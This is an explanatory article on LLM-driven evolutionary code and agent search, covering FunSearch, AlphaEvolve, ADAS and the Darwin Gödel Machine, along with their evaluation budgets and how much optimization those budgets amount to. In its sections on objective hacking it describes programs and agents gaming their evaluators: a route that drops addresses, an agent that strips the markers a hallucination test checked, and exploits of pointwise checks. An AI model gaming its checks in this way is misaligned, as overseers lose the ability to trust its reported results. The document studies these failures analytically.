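# Evaluation Budgets and Objective Hacking in Evolutionary Code and Agent Search

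## What are evolutionary code search and agent search?

Evolutionary code search is a method for improving computer programs automatically. A large language model writes variants of a program, an automatic procedure runs and scores each one, and the variants that score well become the basis for new ones. Agent search applies the same method to AI agents, which are language models equipped with prompts, tools and a workflow for carrying out tasks in several steps. Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025, established the approach, and research groups have since applied it to mathematical constructions, data-centre scheduling, code for graphics chips and the design of coding agents.

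The idea of evolving programs is much older than language models. Genetic programming, the classical version, makes small edits drawn from a fixed list that a researcher has to redesign for each kind of problem. A language model trained on large amounts of human code removes much of this work, because most of its edits produce programs that are at least plausible.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system by its parts, and most of the terms needed here follow from that definition. A candidate is one program or agent that the search proposes and scores. The proposer is the language model that writes new candidates from earlier ones. The evaluator is the automatic procedure that runs a candidate and returns a score. The archive stores earlier candidates, from which the system draws parents for new ones.

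### The search loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, write the central loop of their system in six lines of code. The pseudocode for agent search in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) has nearly the same form. In words:

1. Choose a parent. The system draws one or more candidates from the archive, usually with a preference for high scores.
2. Prompt the proposer. The prompt contains the parent's code, often a few other candidates with their scores, and a request for something better.
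3. Run the evaluator. It executes the new candidate on a set of test inputs and combines the results into a score, for instance by averaging.
4. Store the result. Candidates that crash or return invalid output usually drop out, and the rest enter the archive with their scores.
5. Repeat until the budget for evaluations runs out.

For example, a courier firm might want a program that puts twenty delivery addresses into a good driving order. The evaluator runs each candidate on five stored maps and returns the average number of kilometres it saves compared with visiting the addresses in their listed order. The starting program returns the list unchanged, so it scores 0.

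In the first generation, the proposer reads the starting program and writes three children. Candidate A always picks the nearest unvisited address next and saves 30 km. Candidate B sorts the addresses from west to east and saves 12 km. Candidate C crashes and is eliminated.

For the second generation, the system draws A as the parent. The proposer keeps A's rule and adds a repair step, which reverses a stretch of the route wherever that shortens the whole route. The result, candidate D, saves 41 km.

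D is the parent in the third generation, and it has two children. Candidate E runs D's method from several randomly chosen starting addresses, keeps the shortest route and saves 44 km. Candidate F leaves out every address far from the others. It saves 70 km because the evaluator adds up distances without checking that all twenty addresses are on the route. F now has the best score in the archive, so it is the most likely parent for the fourth generation, and the proposer will receive its code as an example of what works. F's lineage, the chain of parents behind it, runs from the starting program through A and D, both real improvements.

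### Four systems and what they evolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, describes FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind built with university collaborators to evolve a single function. The user supplies an evaluator and a program skeleton, and the search rewrites only the part of the skeleton that makes the critical decision. For the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line, the skeleton adds points one at a time, and the evolved function gives each point a priority. One such function produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The proposer was Codey, a fast code model built on Google's PaLM 2. Its prompt showed two earlier functions in ascending order of score, labelled as versions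 0 and 1, followed by the empty header of version 2.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, evolves whole code files, up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. The user marks the blocks that may change, and a pair of Gemini models proposes search-and-replace edits to them. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that multiplies two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. In much of the mathematical work, the candidates are themselves search programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave each candidate a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good construction and scored it by the best one it found. A single call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of constructions. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve for optimization problems in which the customer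 already has working code and supplies the metrics (*Overview of AlphaEvolve*).

Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS, evolves agent designs. Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Toronto introduced the name and an algorithm called Meta Agent Search in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (August 2024). Each candidate is a scaffold, the code around a language model (prompts, tools, workflow) that makes it an agent. A fixed "meta agent" running on GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new design, writes it as a Python function, checks twice that the design is novel, and repairs it up to five times if it fails to run. The agents it designed ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The best of them answered 53.4 percent of a set of multilingual mathematics problems correctly, against 39.0 percent for the best hand-made design.

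The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops that separate designer and evolves an agent's own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests changes instead of proving them. The search started from one simple coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each round, an agent was chosen as the parent, and a separate model read the log of a task it had failed and wrote a feature request. The parent then carried out that request on a copy of its own code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, up from 20 percent. The team expected a better coder to be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding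 task. The agent could not change the rules for choosing parents.

### How the systems choose parents

A search that builds only on its current best candidate can get stuck on a design that no small change improves. To avoid this, FunSearch evolves separate populations, called islands, in parallel. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an open-ended archive that keeps every agent still able to edit code, however weak. Nearly all of these agents have some chance of becoming a parent, so a poor design can lead to a better one much later.

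Both systems still favour high scores. Within an island, FunSearch groups programs whose scores match on every test input, then picks a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score. A high *T* makes the choice nearly even, while a low *T* makes the highest-scoring group almost certain to be picked. FunSearch lowers *T* as the island fills up and then resets it, so the search alternates between sampling many groups and sampling mostly the highest-scoring ones.

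The Darwin Gödel Machine weights each agent in the draw by the product of 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) and 1/(1 + *n*), where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves 20 percent and has no children gets about 0.05, so it is roughly half as likely to be drawn as the stronger agent with four children. Both formulas use only the measured score to represent quality, so a point gained through a loophole counts as much as one gained through better work.

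### What stays fixed and what changes

All four systems keep the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, fixed during the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods for self-improving agents mainly by whether they update the model's weights or the scaffold around it. Updating the scaffold is usually faster and easier to reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the scripts that train its own model, but Zhang and colleagues left that out because of the cost.

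Gradient training, the standard way to produce a language model, adjusts the model's weights directly. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight *w* would change the model's error *L*, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: *w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the step size. Reinforcement learning on a language model typically adjusts the weights in the same way, but to increase a reward.

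Search needs no such derivative. It keeps or rejects each candidate as a whole, and the score doesn't show which line of code earned it, although the proposer may work that out if the prompt includes the code and the logs. The search stores its gains as text that a person can read, compare with the parent's version and delete. A gradient step spreads the change over all the weights, where nobody can read it in that way. This difference affects how a loophole can be removed. The trick in candidate F is a few lines of Python, and removing F and its descendants from the archive removes the trick from the search, although the proposer may generate it again. A model that has learned a trick through gradient training carries it into later tasks.

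### Three ways a score can mislead

Objective hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues use the term for an agent that earned a perfect score on a test for invented tool calls by removing the markers the test relied on. They compare it to reward hacking, the same problem in reinforcement learning, and to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Luck and overfitting also inflate scores, but they are not objective hacking and call for different remedies.

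An agent's score depends partly on luck, because language models give different answers on different runs and some programs make random choices. Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of solving each of twenty questions. Its score on a single pass will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and a search that keeps the best of many such agents will tend to keep a lucky one. Averaging five passes cuts the typical error to about 5 points. Hu and colleagues did this for a set of visual puzzles, scoring every agent five times on the twenty questions used in the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine saves money by testing in stages. On SWE-bench, it tests an agent on 10 tasks, then 50 more, and tests only the leading agents on a further 140. In the courier example, E might save 42 km on average but have scored 44 on a lucky run. Nothing is wrong with E's code, and running it again corrects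 the score.

Overfitting means that a candidate does the task in a way that suits the test items better than others of the same kind. A courier program with constants tuned to the five stored maps would do worse on a sixth. The remedy is a held-out test, which the search never sees. Pelleriti and colleagues applied one to programs that four search systems had evolved for programming-contest problems, for which the contest organizer keeps a private set of test cases. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems checked. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 private points on the same problem.

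A loophole is a gap between what the evaluator checks and what its author wanted, and exploiting one is objective hacking proper. Candidate F would save its 70 km again on a second run, and it would also do well on new maps if the same evaluator scored them, so neither repeating the run nor using that evaluator on held-out maps would expose the loophole. Someone has to read the code, look at the routes, or score them with a check that does not share the gap. Georgiev and colleagues had this problem with AlphaEvolve when some of their evaluators tested only separate points for a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, and the search exploited the difference.

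The line between overfitting and hacking is not always sharp. A program that looks up stored test answers fails on new items, as an overfitted program does, but it makes no attempt at the task. It is better counted as hacking, because its score reflects no ability. Such memorization was possible in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the model that wrote the feature requests could see the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues read logs and code changes and found no sign of memorized tests. Stored answers also could not have produced the gain on Polyglot, a second coding benchmark that played no part in the SWE-bench run. The best agent from that run solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent.

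Researchers often call loopholes of this kind emergent, meaning that nobody programmed or requested them. The user wrote an evaluator, the proposer was asked for a better program, and selection kept what scored well. The term implies nothing about intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, including creatures that covered ground by exploiting potential energy, in effect by falling over, and programs that exploited bugs in the simulator. Most of those systems made blind random changes and had no capacity for intent. A language model does not edit blindly, and it may well have read about ways to game a test, but the score is not enough to determine whether it wrote a given loophole on purpose.

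## How many candidates do these systems evaluate?

The number of candidates a search evaluates affects how likely it is to find a loophole, as well as how much progress it makes. Published runs range from 25 candidates to about two million, and most of those from 2026 fall between about 80 and 1,700. These counts are hard to compare directly because one candidate may cost a fraction of a cent and another several hundred dollars.

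### Candidates, model calls and evaluation cells

Researchers usually count candidates. They also report "iterations", "generations" or "samples", which mostly mean one attempt to produce a candidate. Some attempts fail or repeat an earlier program. Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace dataset covers 121 runs of 100 iterations each. It holds 10,672 unique programs and 18,400 model calls, or about 88 programs and 152 calls per run.

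Model calls outnumber candidates because a single candidate can take several calls. In ADAS, each design takes three to eight steps because the meta agent checks for novelty and makes repairs. Other systems discard some proposals before testing them. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system from Sakana AI that compares each new program with those already in the archive. If the new program is nearly identical to an archived one, a second language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system drops the program if it is not. Dropped programs use model calls but don't count as candidates.

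Agent search needs a further unit of measurement, because an agent has to attempt many tasks before it has a useful score. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, call one run of one candidate on one task an evaluation cell. With 80 proposed candidates and 300 tasks in their searches, testing every candidate on every task would take 24,000 cells. Each cell can involve several model calls. When Lange and colleagues evolved agents for competition mathematics, they tested 75 scaffolds on 30 questions, three times each, and allowed up to ten calls per question. That is 6,750 cells and up to 67,500 calls, nearly all of them for testing.

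The size of the difference between two systems can depend heavily on the unit used to compare them. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on twelve problems that required recovering a scientific equation from data. LLM-SR, which writes each candidate in a single call, used 12,000 evaluations, 12,000 calls and $111. Their own system, also called AgenticEvolve, lets an agent run experiments before it submits a candidate, and it used 316 evaluations, 4,939 calls and $6.54. LLM-SR used 38 times as many evaluations, but only 2.4 times as many calls and 17 times as much money. Most of the money spent on LLM-SR went to long reasoning, because the model had no tools for testing its ideas.

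### Budgets of published runs

The table below also includes figures from two more studies. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for deciding what to discard from the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save a language model from reprocessing a long text. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built Vesper, a system in which a coding agent writes each candidate. They compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve that makes one model call per candidate.

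| System and task | Year | Candidates per run | Tasks per candidate | Time | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, admissible set | 2023 | about 2 million | 1 problem | 2 days | $800–1,400 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
| ADAS, visual puzzles | 2024 | 25 | 20, five times each | – | – | Hu and colleagues |
| AlphaEvolve, mathematics | 2025 | thousands | usually 1 problem | – | a few dollars on an easy problem | Georgiev and colleagues |
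| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 2025 | 80 | 10, 60 or 200 | 2 weeks | $22,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ShinkaEvolve, circle packing | 2025 | 150 | 1 problem | – | – | Lange and colleagues |
| ShinkaEvolve, mathematics agents | 2025 | 75 | 30, three times each | – | – | Lange and colleagues |
| ShinkaEvolve, model training | 2025 | 30 | 1 training run | – | – | Lange and colleagues |
| EvoTrace, four systems | 2026 | 100 | 1 problem | – | – | Pelleriti and colleagues |
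| Scaffold evolution | 2026 | 80 | up to 300 | – | – | Luo and colleagues |
| AgenticEvolve, packing and scheduling | 2026 | 90 | 100 sequences or 50 simulations | – | $0.60–4.48 | Peng and colleagues |
| OpenEvolve, same tasks | 2026 | up to 180 | 100 sequences or 50 simulations | – | $0.48–3.06 | Peng and colleagues |
| KV-cache rules | 2026 | 100–1,500 | part of a benchmark, in two stages | 4 hours to 3 weeks | – | Poudel and colleagues |
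| Vesper, circle packing | 2026 | 87–742 | 1 problem | 4–20 hours | $42–391 | Ishibashi and colleagues |
| OpenEvolve, same task and tokens | 2026 | 1,487–1,671 | 1 problem | – | $27–245 | Ishibashi and colleagues |

The table gives the nominal number of attempts where a study reports only that. Time and cost also depend on hardware and prices at the time, so they indicate only an order of magnitude.

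### Mathematical search

The FunSearch figure comes from a problem related to cap sets. An admissible set is a collection of vectors from which mathematicians can derive how fast cap sets grow with dimension. Finding one with 3,003 vectors took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating a run of that size would take two days, with 15 graphics chips for the proposer and five servers running 160 evaluators in parallel. That is about twelve programs per second, each costing less than a tenth of a cent.

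Two of the five runs found the full set, so each success took about five million programs on average. The price estimate also assumes StarCoder, an open model, whereas both successful runs used Google's Codey. None of the five StarCoder runs found the full set, but they came close enough to improve on the best earlier bound.

The record cap set of 512 points was much rarer, appearing in only 4 of 140 runs. If each of those runs was as large as the admissible-set runs, all 140 together would have evaluated 280 million programs and cost between $112,000 and $196,000. The actual total may have been quite different, but the budget for one run clearly understates the effort needed to get a result that few runs reach.

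The number of candidates also means little unless we know what generated them. For comparison, the FunSearch team replaced the language model with random code edits. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full set.

There is no such exact count for AlphaEvolve. A comparison table that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce from the original AlphaEvolve paper lists "millions" of model samples for FunSearch and "thousands" for AlphaEvolve. According to the table, FunSearch can spend up to 20 minutes on one processor evaluating a program, while AlphaEvolve can spend hours on several accelerators. The table also lists gains from using the strongest language models for AlphaEvolve but not for FunSearch.

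Even "thousands" depends on what one counts, because many of AlphaEvolve's candidates are themselves programs that search for mathematical constructions. Suppose a run evaluates 1,000 such programs, and each tries a million constructions in 100 seconds. The run then examines a billion constructions in about 28 hours of processor time. Each new program also starts from the best construction found so far and has to improve it.

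Both levels of search can exploit a flawed evaluator. The outer search favours any program that the evaluator scores highly. If that program uses the same scoring rule to guide its own search, it can find the flaw by brute force, even if the language model never identified it. A thousand candidate programs can run a billion trials against the evaluator in this way.

ShinkaEvolve needed far fewer programs on one of AlphaEvolve's test problems, packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. It beat AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635 within 150 evaluations. The evaluator in that run allowed circles to overlap by up to a millionth. Lange and colleagues could make the solution exact afterwards by shrinking every circle slightly. When they repeated the search with AlphaEvolve's exact check, it needed more evaluations, so the evaluator's strictness also affects the budget.

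Few of the candidates in a run contribute to its best program. In EvoTrace, the median lineage of the best program in a 100-iteration run was six steps long for mathematical problems and four for programming contests. Pelleriti and colleagues found that most of the budget went to dead-end branches. The best program typically appeared three-quarters of the way through a mathematical run and about halfway through a programming one. The evaluator also scored the candidates in dead-end branches, so they still count toward the chance that a search finds a loophole.

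### Agent search and staged testing

Agent search has used small numbers of candidates from the start. In the ADAS experiment on visual puzzles, the meta agent designed 25 agents. Each agent answered 20 questions five times, for 100 answers per agent and 2,500 for the search. To check the results, Hu and colleagues also ran every agent five times on 60 held-out questions, which took another 7,500 answers, three times as many as the search.

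The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in its SWE-bench run. It first tested each agent on 10 tasks to check whether the agent could still edit code, and tested those that could on 50 more. It tested an agent on the last 140 tasks only if the agent had solved more than 40 percent of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.

If all 80 agents had passed the first stage, the run would have used 80 × 60 = 4,800 cells, plus 140 for each promoted agent. But Zhang and colleagues report that only 51.3 percent of the agents, about 41, kept the basic ability to edit code. With 41 agents evaluated on 60 tasks and the other 39 on 10, the total comes to about 2,850 cells before promotions.

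The reported costs fit this estimate. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, or just under $6 per cell, so 2,850 cells would cost about $16,600. The remaining $5,400 or so of the $22,000 must have covered the extra tests, at about $820 per promoted agent, and the agents' work on their own code. Most of the money was therefore probably spent on testing. Without the first stage, the 39 agents that could no longer edit code would have added about 1,950 cells and $11,400.

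The team also ran the search for 80 iterations on Polyglot, the other coding benchmark, but used a cheaper model for testing. Testing on 60 tasks cost about $5, a seventieth of the price on SWE-bench, so runs with the same number of candidates can differ greatly in cost.

Poudel and colleagues relied on staging even more heavily. Their proposer, a locally run model, took about 30 seconds to write a change. The first test took 60 to 90 seconds and the second took 300 to 450 seconds, but only about 12 percent of programs reached the second test. At that rate, about 180 of the 1,500 programs in their longest run would have received the full test. That run still took about three weeks, or 20 minutes per iteration, compared with roughly three minutes per iteration in the 100-iteration runs. The scaled-up runs used larger test sets in the second stage, which explains at least part of the difference.

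Luo and colleagues asked how many cells a search needs. Their method, EvalAlloc, tests the first ten candidates on all 300 tasks and uses the results to pick the tasks that best separate good candidates from bad ones. It then tests each of the other 70 candidates on only 60 tasks, most of which are the same for every candidate. The search takes 7,200 cells instead of 24,000. Afterwards, a knockout stage tests the leading candidates on more and more tasks, until the last eight have been tested on all 300.

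EvalAlloc used about half as many cells as full evaluation, including those in the knockout stage. Its average score on held-out tasks was slightly higher with both evolution systems the team tried (0.708 against 0.697, and 0.723 against 0.709). Each setting had only three runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The results support the claim that half the cells are enough, but they give little support to the claim that fewer are better. Feedback during the search did matter, since the averages fell to 0.678 and 0.640 when candidates received no scores until a knockout stage at the end.

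Using half the cells did not always cut the cost in half. With ShinkaEvolve as the evolution system, EvalAlloc used 52 percent of the cells but 65 percent of the tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for language models. Higher-scoring agents tended to use more tokens per task, and EvalAlloc tested those agents most.

### Have budgets moved towards fewer, costlier candidates?

In published work on mathematical and algorithmic search, the number of candidates per run has fallen. FunSearch needed about two million programs in 2023, while comparable runs in 2026 evaluated between 90 and about 1,700. The average cost per candidate rose, from less than a tenth of a cent for FunSearch to between 0.7 and 5 cents for AgenticEvolve and between 38 cents and $1.16 for Vesper. These systems worked on different problems, so the trend alone doesn't show that costlier candidates are a better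 use of money. Two of the 2026 studies compared cheaper and costlier candidates on the same task.

Ishibashi and colleagues gave Vesper and OpenEvolve 40 million tokens each for the circle-packing problem. OpenEvolve used about 25,000 tokens per candidate and produced about 1,500 candidates. Vesper's agents, which could read files, run code and correct their own errors before submitting, used between 54,000 and 465,000 tokens per candidate. Excluding candidates that gamed the evaluator, Vesper's best scores ranged from 2.612 to 2.636, depending on the model and settings, and OpenEvolve's ranged from 2.419 to 2.541.

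The strongest agent model cost more per token, so runs with equal token counts did not cost the same. The team also gave OpenEvolve 146 million tokens, which cost about as much as Vesper's most expensive runs ($392). OpenEvolve produced 4,239 candidates and reached only 2.502, while Vesper reached AlphaEvolve's level after about $38. The gap is large, but there were only two runs per setting, and the two systems differ in more than the effort they put into each candidate.

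Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of that effort more cleanly. They ran AgenticEvolve with and without its tool for experiments, keeping everything else the same, including the 90 candidates per run. One task was to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. With experiments, the evolved rules used 3.4 to 4.5 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.5 to 6.3 percent without. Experiments made a run several times as expensive, but at equal cost they still gave better results on bin packing with all three language models tested. On a scheduling task, the version without experiments was ahead at first, and the version with experiments caught up only after it had cost at least as much as a complete run of the other.

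Generating more candidates with a cheaper model is still better value on some problems. Georgiev and colleagues compared a small language model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a fairly simple problem about inequalities, the small model needed about twice as many calls, so running it many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound. On a harder problem in finite geometry, it did not find the most elaborate constructions. The KV-cache study also still includes long runs with a cheap proposer, although the rule it presents as its main result came from a run of only 100 iterations.

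The number of candidates has not fallen in agent search. The runs in the table had 25 candidates in 2024, 75 and 80 in 2025, and 80 in 2026. Over the same period, the number of cells in a full evaluation rose from 2,500 to 24,000, because the candidates and the cells per candidate both roughly tripled. Cheaper testing may have helped, since Luo and colleagues ran their agents on a small model with 9 billion parameters, on their own hardware.

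The number of candidates evaluated in mathematical search has also fallen partly because of how evaluations are counted. A Vesper agent can run the evaluator while it works, but only the version it submits counts as a candidate. AgenticEvolve allows up to ten experiments per submission, so a run with 90 candidates may include as many as 900 experiments. In one bin-packing run, the agent generated 400 test sequences and used them to tune the 13 numbers in its rule before submitting anything.

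Whether this hidden testing gives an agent more chances to find a loophole depends on what the agent can access. In the bin-packing task, the evaluator and its test data were not in the agent's working directory, so the agent could practise the task but not test how the scoring worked. A Vesper agent that runs the evaluator sees how each change affects the score, and a count of 87 or 742 candidates excludes those trials.

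## How much optimization does such a budget amount to?

Search budgets can be compared by how rare a program they allow a search to find. A system that keeps the best of *N* independent candidates usually ends up with one from roughly the top 1/*N* of what its proposer writes. This selection can be measured in bits, where each bit halves that fraction. The best of 80 candidates represents 6.3 bits of selection and the best of two million represents 20.9, so a budget 25,000 times as large adds only about 15 bits. Evolutionary search can go well beyond these figures, because each generation starts from programs that earlier generations selected.

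### The best of *N* independent candidates

Suppose the proposer writes *N* programs from the same prompt, without seeing any results, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Picking one program out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits of selection. With 64 programs that is 6 bits, and each doubling of the budget adds one more.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far selection moves the outcome from what the proposer would normally write. Each program's probability of winning is divided by its probability of being produced in a single draw, and the logarithm of this ratio is averaged over the winners. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and one bit if selection typically makes a winning program twice as likely as in a single draw. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

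Let *u* be a program's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The winner of *N* independent draws has a rank of at most *u* only if all *N* draws do, which has probability *u*ᴺ. The winner's rank therefore has a probability density of *N*·*u*ᴺ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average of ln(*N*·*u*ᴺ⁻¹) over the winners. Since ln *u* averages −1/*N* for winners, the divergence is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* nats.

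For 80 candidates, the result is ln 80 − 79/80 = 4.38 − 0.99 = 3.39 nats, or 4.9 bits. The table repeats this calculation for two larger budgets. It uses 5,000 for AlphaEvolve because the published figure is only "thousands".

| Candidates | Comparable run | Bits of selection | Largest shift (nats) | Largest shift (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 5,000 | AlphaEvolve | 12.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
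| 2 million | FunSearch | 20.9 | 13.5 | 19.5 |

Researchers had often used this formula as the exact shift, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. The calculation above assumes that no two candidates tie, and ties reduce the shift. In the paper's simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. Selection can make a 1 almost certain, but the shift never exceeds one bit, while the formula keeps growing with *N*. The formula is close to exact when the proposer is very unlikely to write the same program twice in a run, but it greatly overstates the shift when the best program is one that the proposer writes often.

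Selecting the best of *N* independent draws can make any type of program at most *N* times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the proposer uses a certain trick in one program out of a million, the best of 80 will contain it in at most one run out of 12,500. With two million draws per run, the trick will appear at least once in about 86 percent of runs, and a program that uses it will be selected if no other program scores higher.

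The count should include every run from which a team chose its result. FunSearch used 140 runs to find its record cap set, and picking the best of that many equally large runs adds another 7.1 bits.

### Selection that builds on earlier selection

In an evolutionary search, the draws are not independent, because the proposer starts from programs that have already survived selection. A feature that was rare in the first generation can therefore be common in the tenth.

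Suppose a system divides 80 candidates into 20 generations of four. In each generation, the proposer writes four variants of the current program, and the system keeps the best. Each choice is worth 2 bits, so the total is 40 bits, compared with 6.3 for one choice among all 80. The possible shift in each generation is up to ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, so over 20 generations it is up to 18.4 bits instead of 4.9. The baseline for this shift is a chain of 20 edits picked at random, rather than a single draw.

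*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) explains informally why many small steps can reach programs that a single draw almost never produces. Suppose a good program is six edits from the starting program, six being the median length of a winning lineage in EvoTrace's mathematical runs. If the proposer has a 1 percent chance of making each edit, its chance of making all six in a row without feedback is one in a trillion. A search that recognizes and keeps each useful edit needs about 100 attempts per step, or 600 in total. As independent draws, those 600 attempts would amount to 9.2 bits of optimization, but the six steps together amount to about 40.

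This arithmetic is a best case. It assumes that every intermediate program scores well enough to stay in the archive and become a parent, whereas most candidates in real searches are dead ends. The proposer might also write the final program in one attempt, without the six edits, in which case the steps save less. The same arithmetic also applies to loopholes, so a search can find a trick that takes several edits if each partial version raises the score.

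*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of building on earlier candidates. Every method had the same budget of 25,600 samples from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which amounts to 14.6 bits of optimization if the samples are independent. One task was to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The best kernel from independent samples ran in 5,352 microseconds. When the model could start from earlier solutions, the best kernel ran in 2,061 microseconds.

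Independent attempts had a less consistent advantage in mathematics. On a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about overlaps between two sets of numbers, the best of 25,600 independent attempts reached a bound of 0.380906, where lower is better. OpenEvolve reached 0.380965 with the same model and budget, and AlphaEvolve had earlier reached 0.380924. OpenEvolve did better than independent attempts on two other problems about autocorrelation, which is how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself.

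The mixed result has two likely causes. In the mathematical tasks, each candidate could run its own optimization code for up to ten minutes, so even an independent attempt included a search. OpenEvolve's prompts also grew so long that many responses hit the length limit before finishing.

### How much feedback the evaluator returns

The 40-bit figure depends on how the search arranges its candidates. Counting the information the evaluator returns gives a limit that holds for any arrangement. If the evaluator returns only the number of tasks solved out of 60, there are 61 possible results, so one evaluation carries at most log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits, and 80 evaluations carry at most 474 bits.

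The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged testing lowers this figure. About 39 of its 80 agents could no longer edit code and took only the first ten tasks, which allow 11 possible results, or 3.5 bits per agent. With the other 41 agents at 5.9 bits each, the total is about 378 bits before the extra tests for the leading agents. The true figure is lower still, because some scores are much more likely than others.

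This limit applies to what the search can learn about the evaluator. Suppose a benchmark has 60 secret answers, each a random 20-bit number. Together they contain 1,200 bits, so a search that receives only 474 bits of scores can't work them all out, no matter how good its proposer is. But the proposer can also use what it already knows, so a single bit of feedback can prompt a language model to write a thousand lines of code if it learned to write them during training.

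In practice, agent search returns much more than the number of tasks solved. A list of which tasks an agent solved would carry up to 60 bits per evaluation, or 4,800 bits for 80 agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent also uses the log of a task it failed. A 5,000-token log with just one bit per token would contain about ten times as much information as all 80 scores. Most of that text has little to do with improving the agent, but it can include error messages, test names and other details of how the evaluator works. The 474-bit limit therefore can't rule out memorized answers in that system. As evidence against overfitting, Zhang and colleagues report that the best agent improved on Polyglot, which the search never used.

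### How this compares with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on a language model, the model writes several answers to each question and a grader scores them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Each answer, called an episode, may be thousands of tokens long but typically receives only one score.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that reinforcement learning gains roughly one bit of information per episode. The update depends on a single number, which is how far an answer scored above or below the average for its question. Learning from example answers can draw information from every token. When episodes are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning therefore takes in about a thousand times less information per token than learning from examples.

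The article applies this estimate to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, that is 5.3 million bits, about 11,000 times the limit of 474 bits for 80 solved counts.

The gap is smaller if we compare individual attempts. A reinforcement-learning episode, much like an evaluation cell, is one graded attempt at one task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench used about 2,850 cells before the extra tests, so DeepSeek's run had nearly 1,900 times as many graded attempts. FunSearch scored two million programs, which is within a factor of three of DeepSeek's total. Program search can therefore involve a comparable amount of feedback to reinforcement learning, while agent search involves far less because testing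 an agent is expensive.

Schulman and his colleagues predicted that if reinforcement learning takes in so little information, a small number of trainable parameters should be enough to store it. They tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. In one run, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per episode. Training the smallest possible LoRA add-on for this model, which has 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all the weights. The result fits the estimate of one bit per episode, but it would also fit one several times higher.

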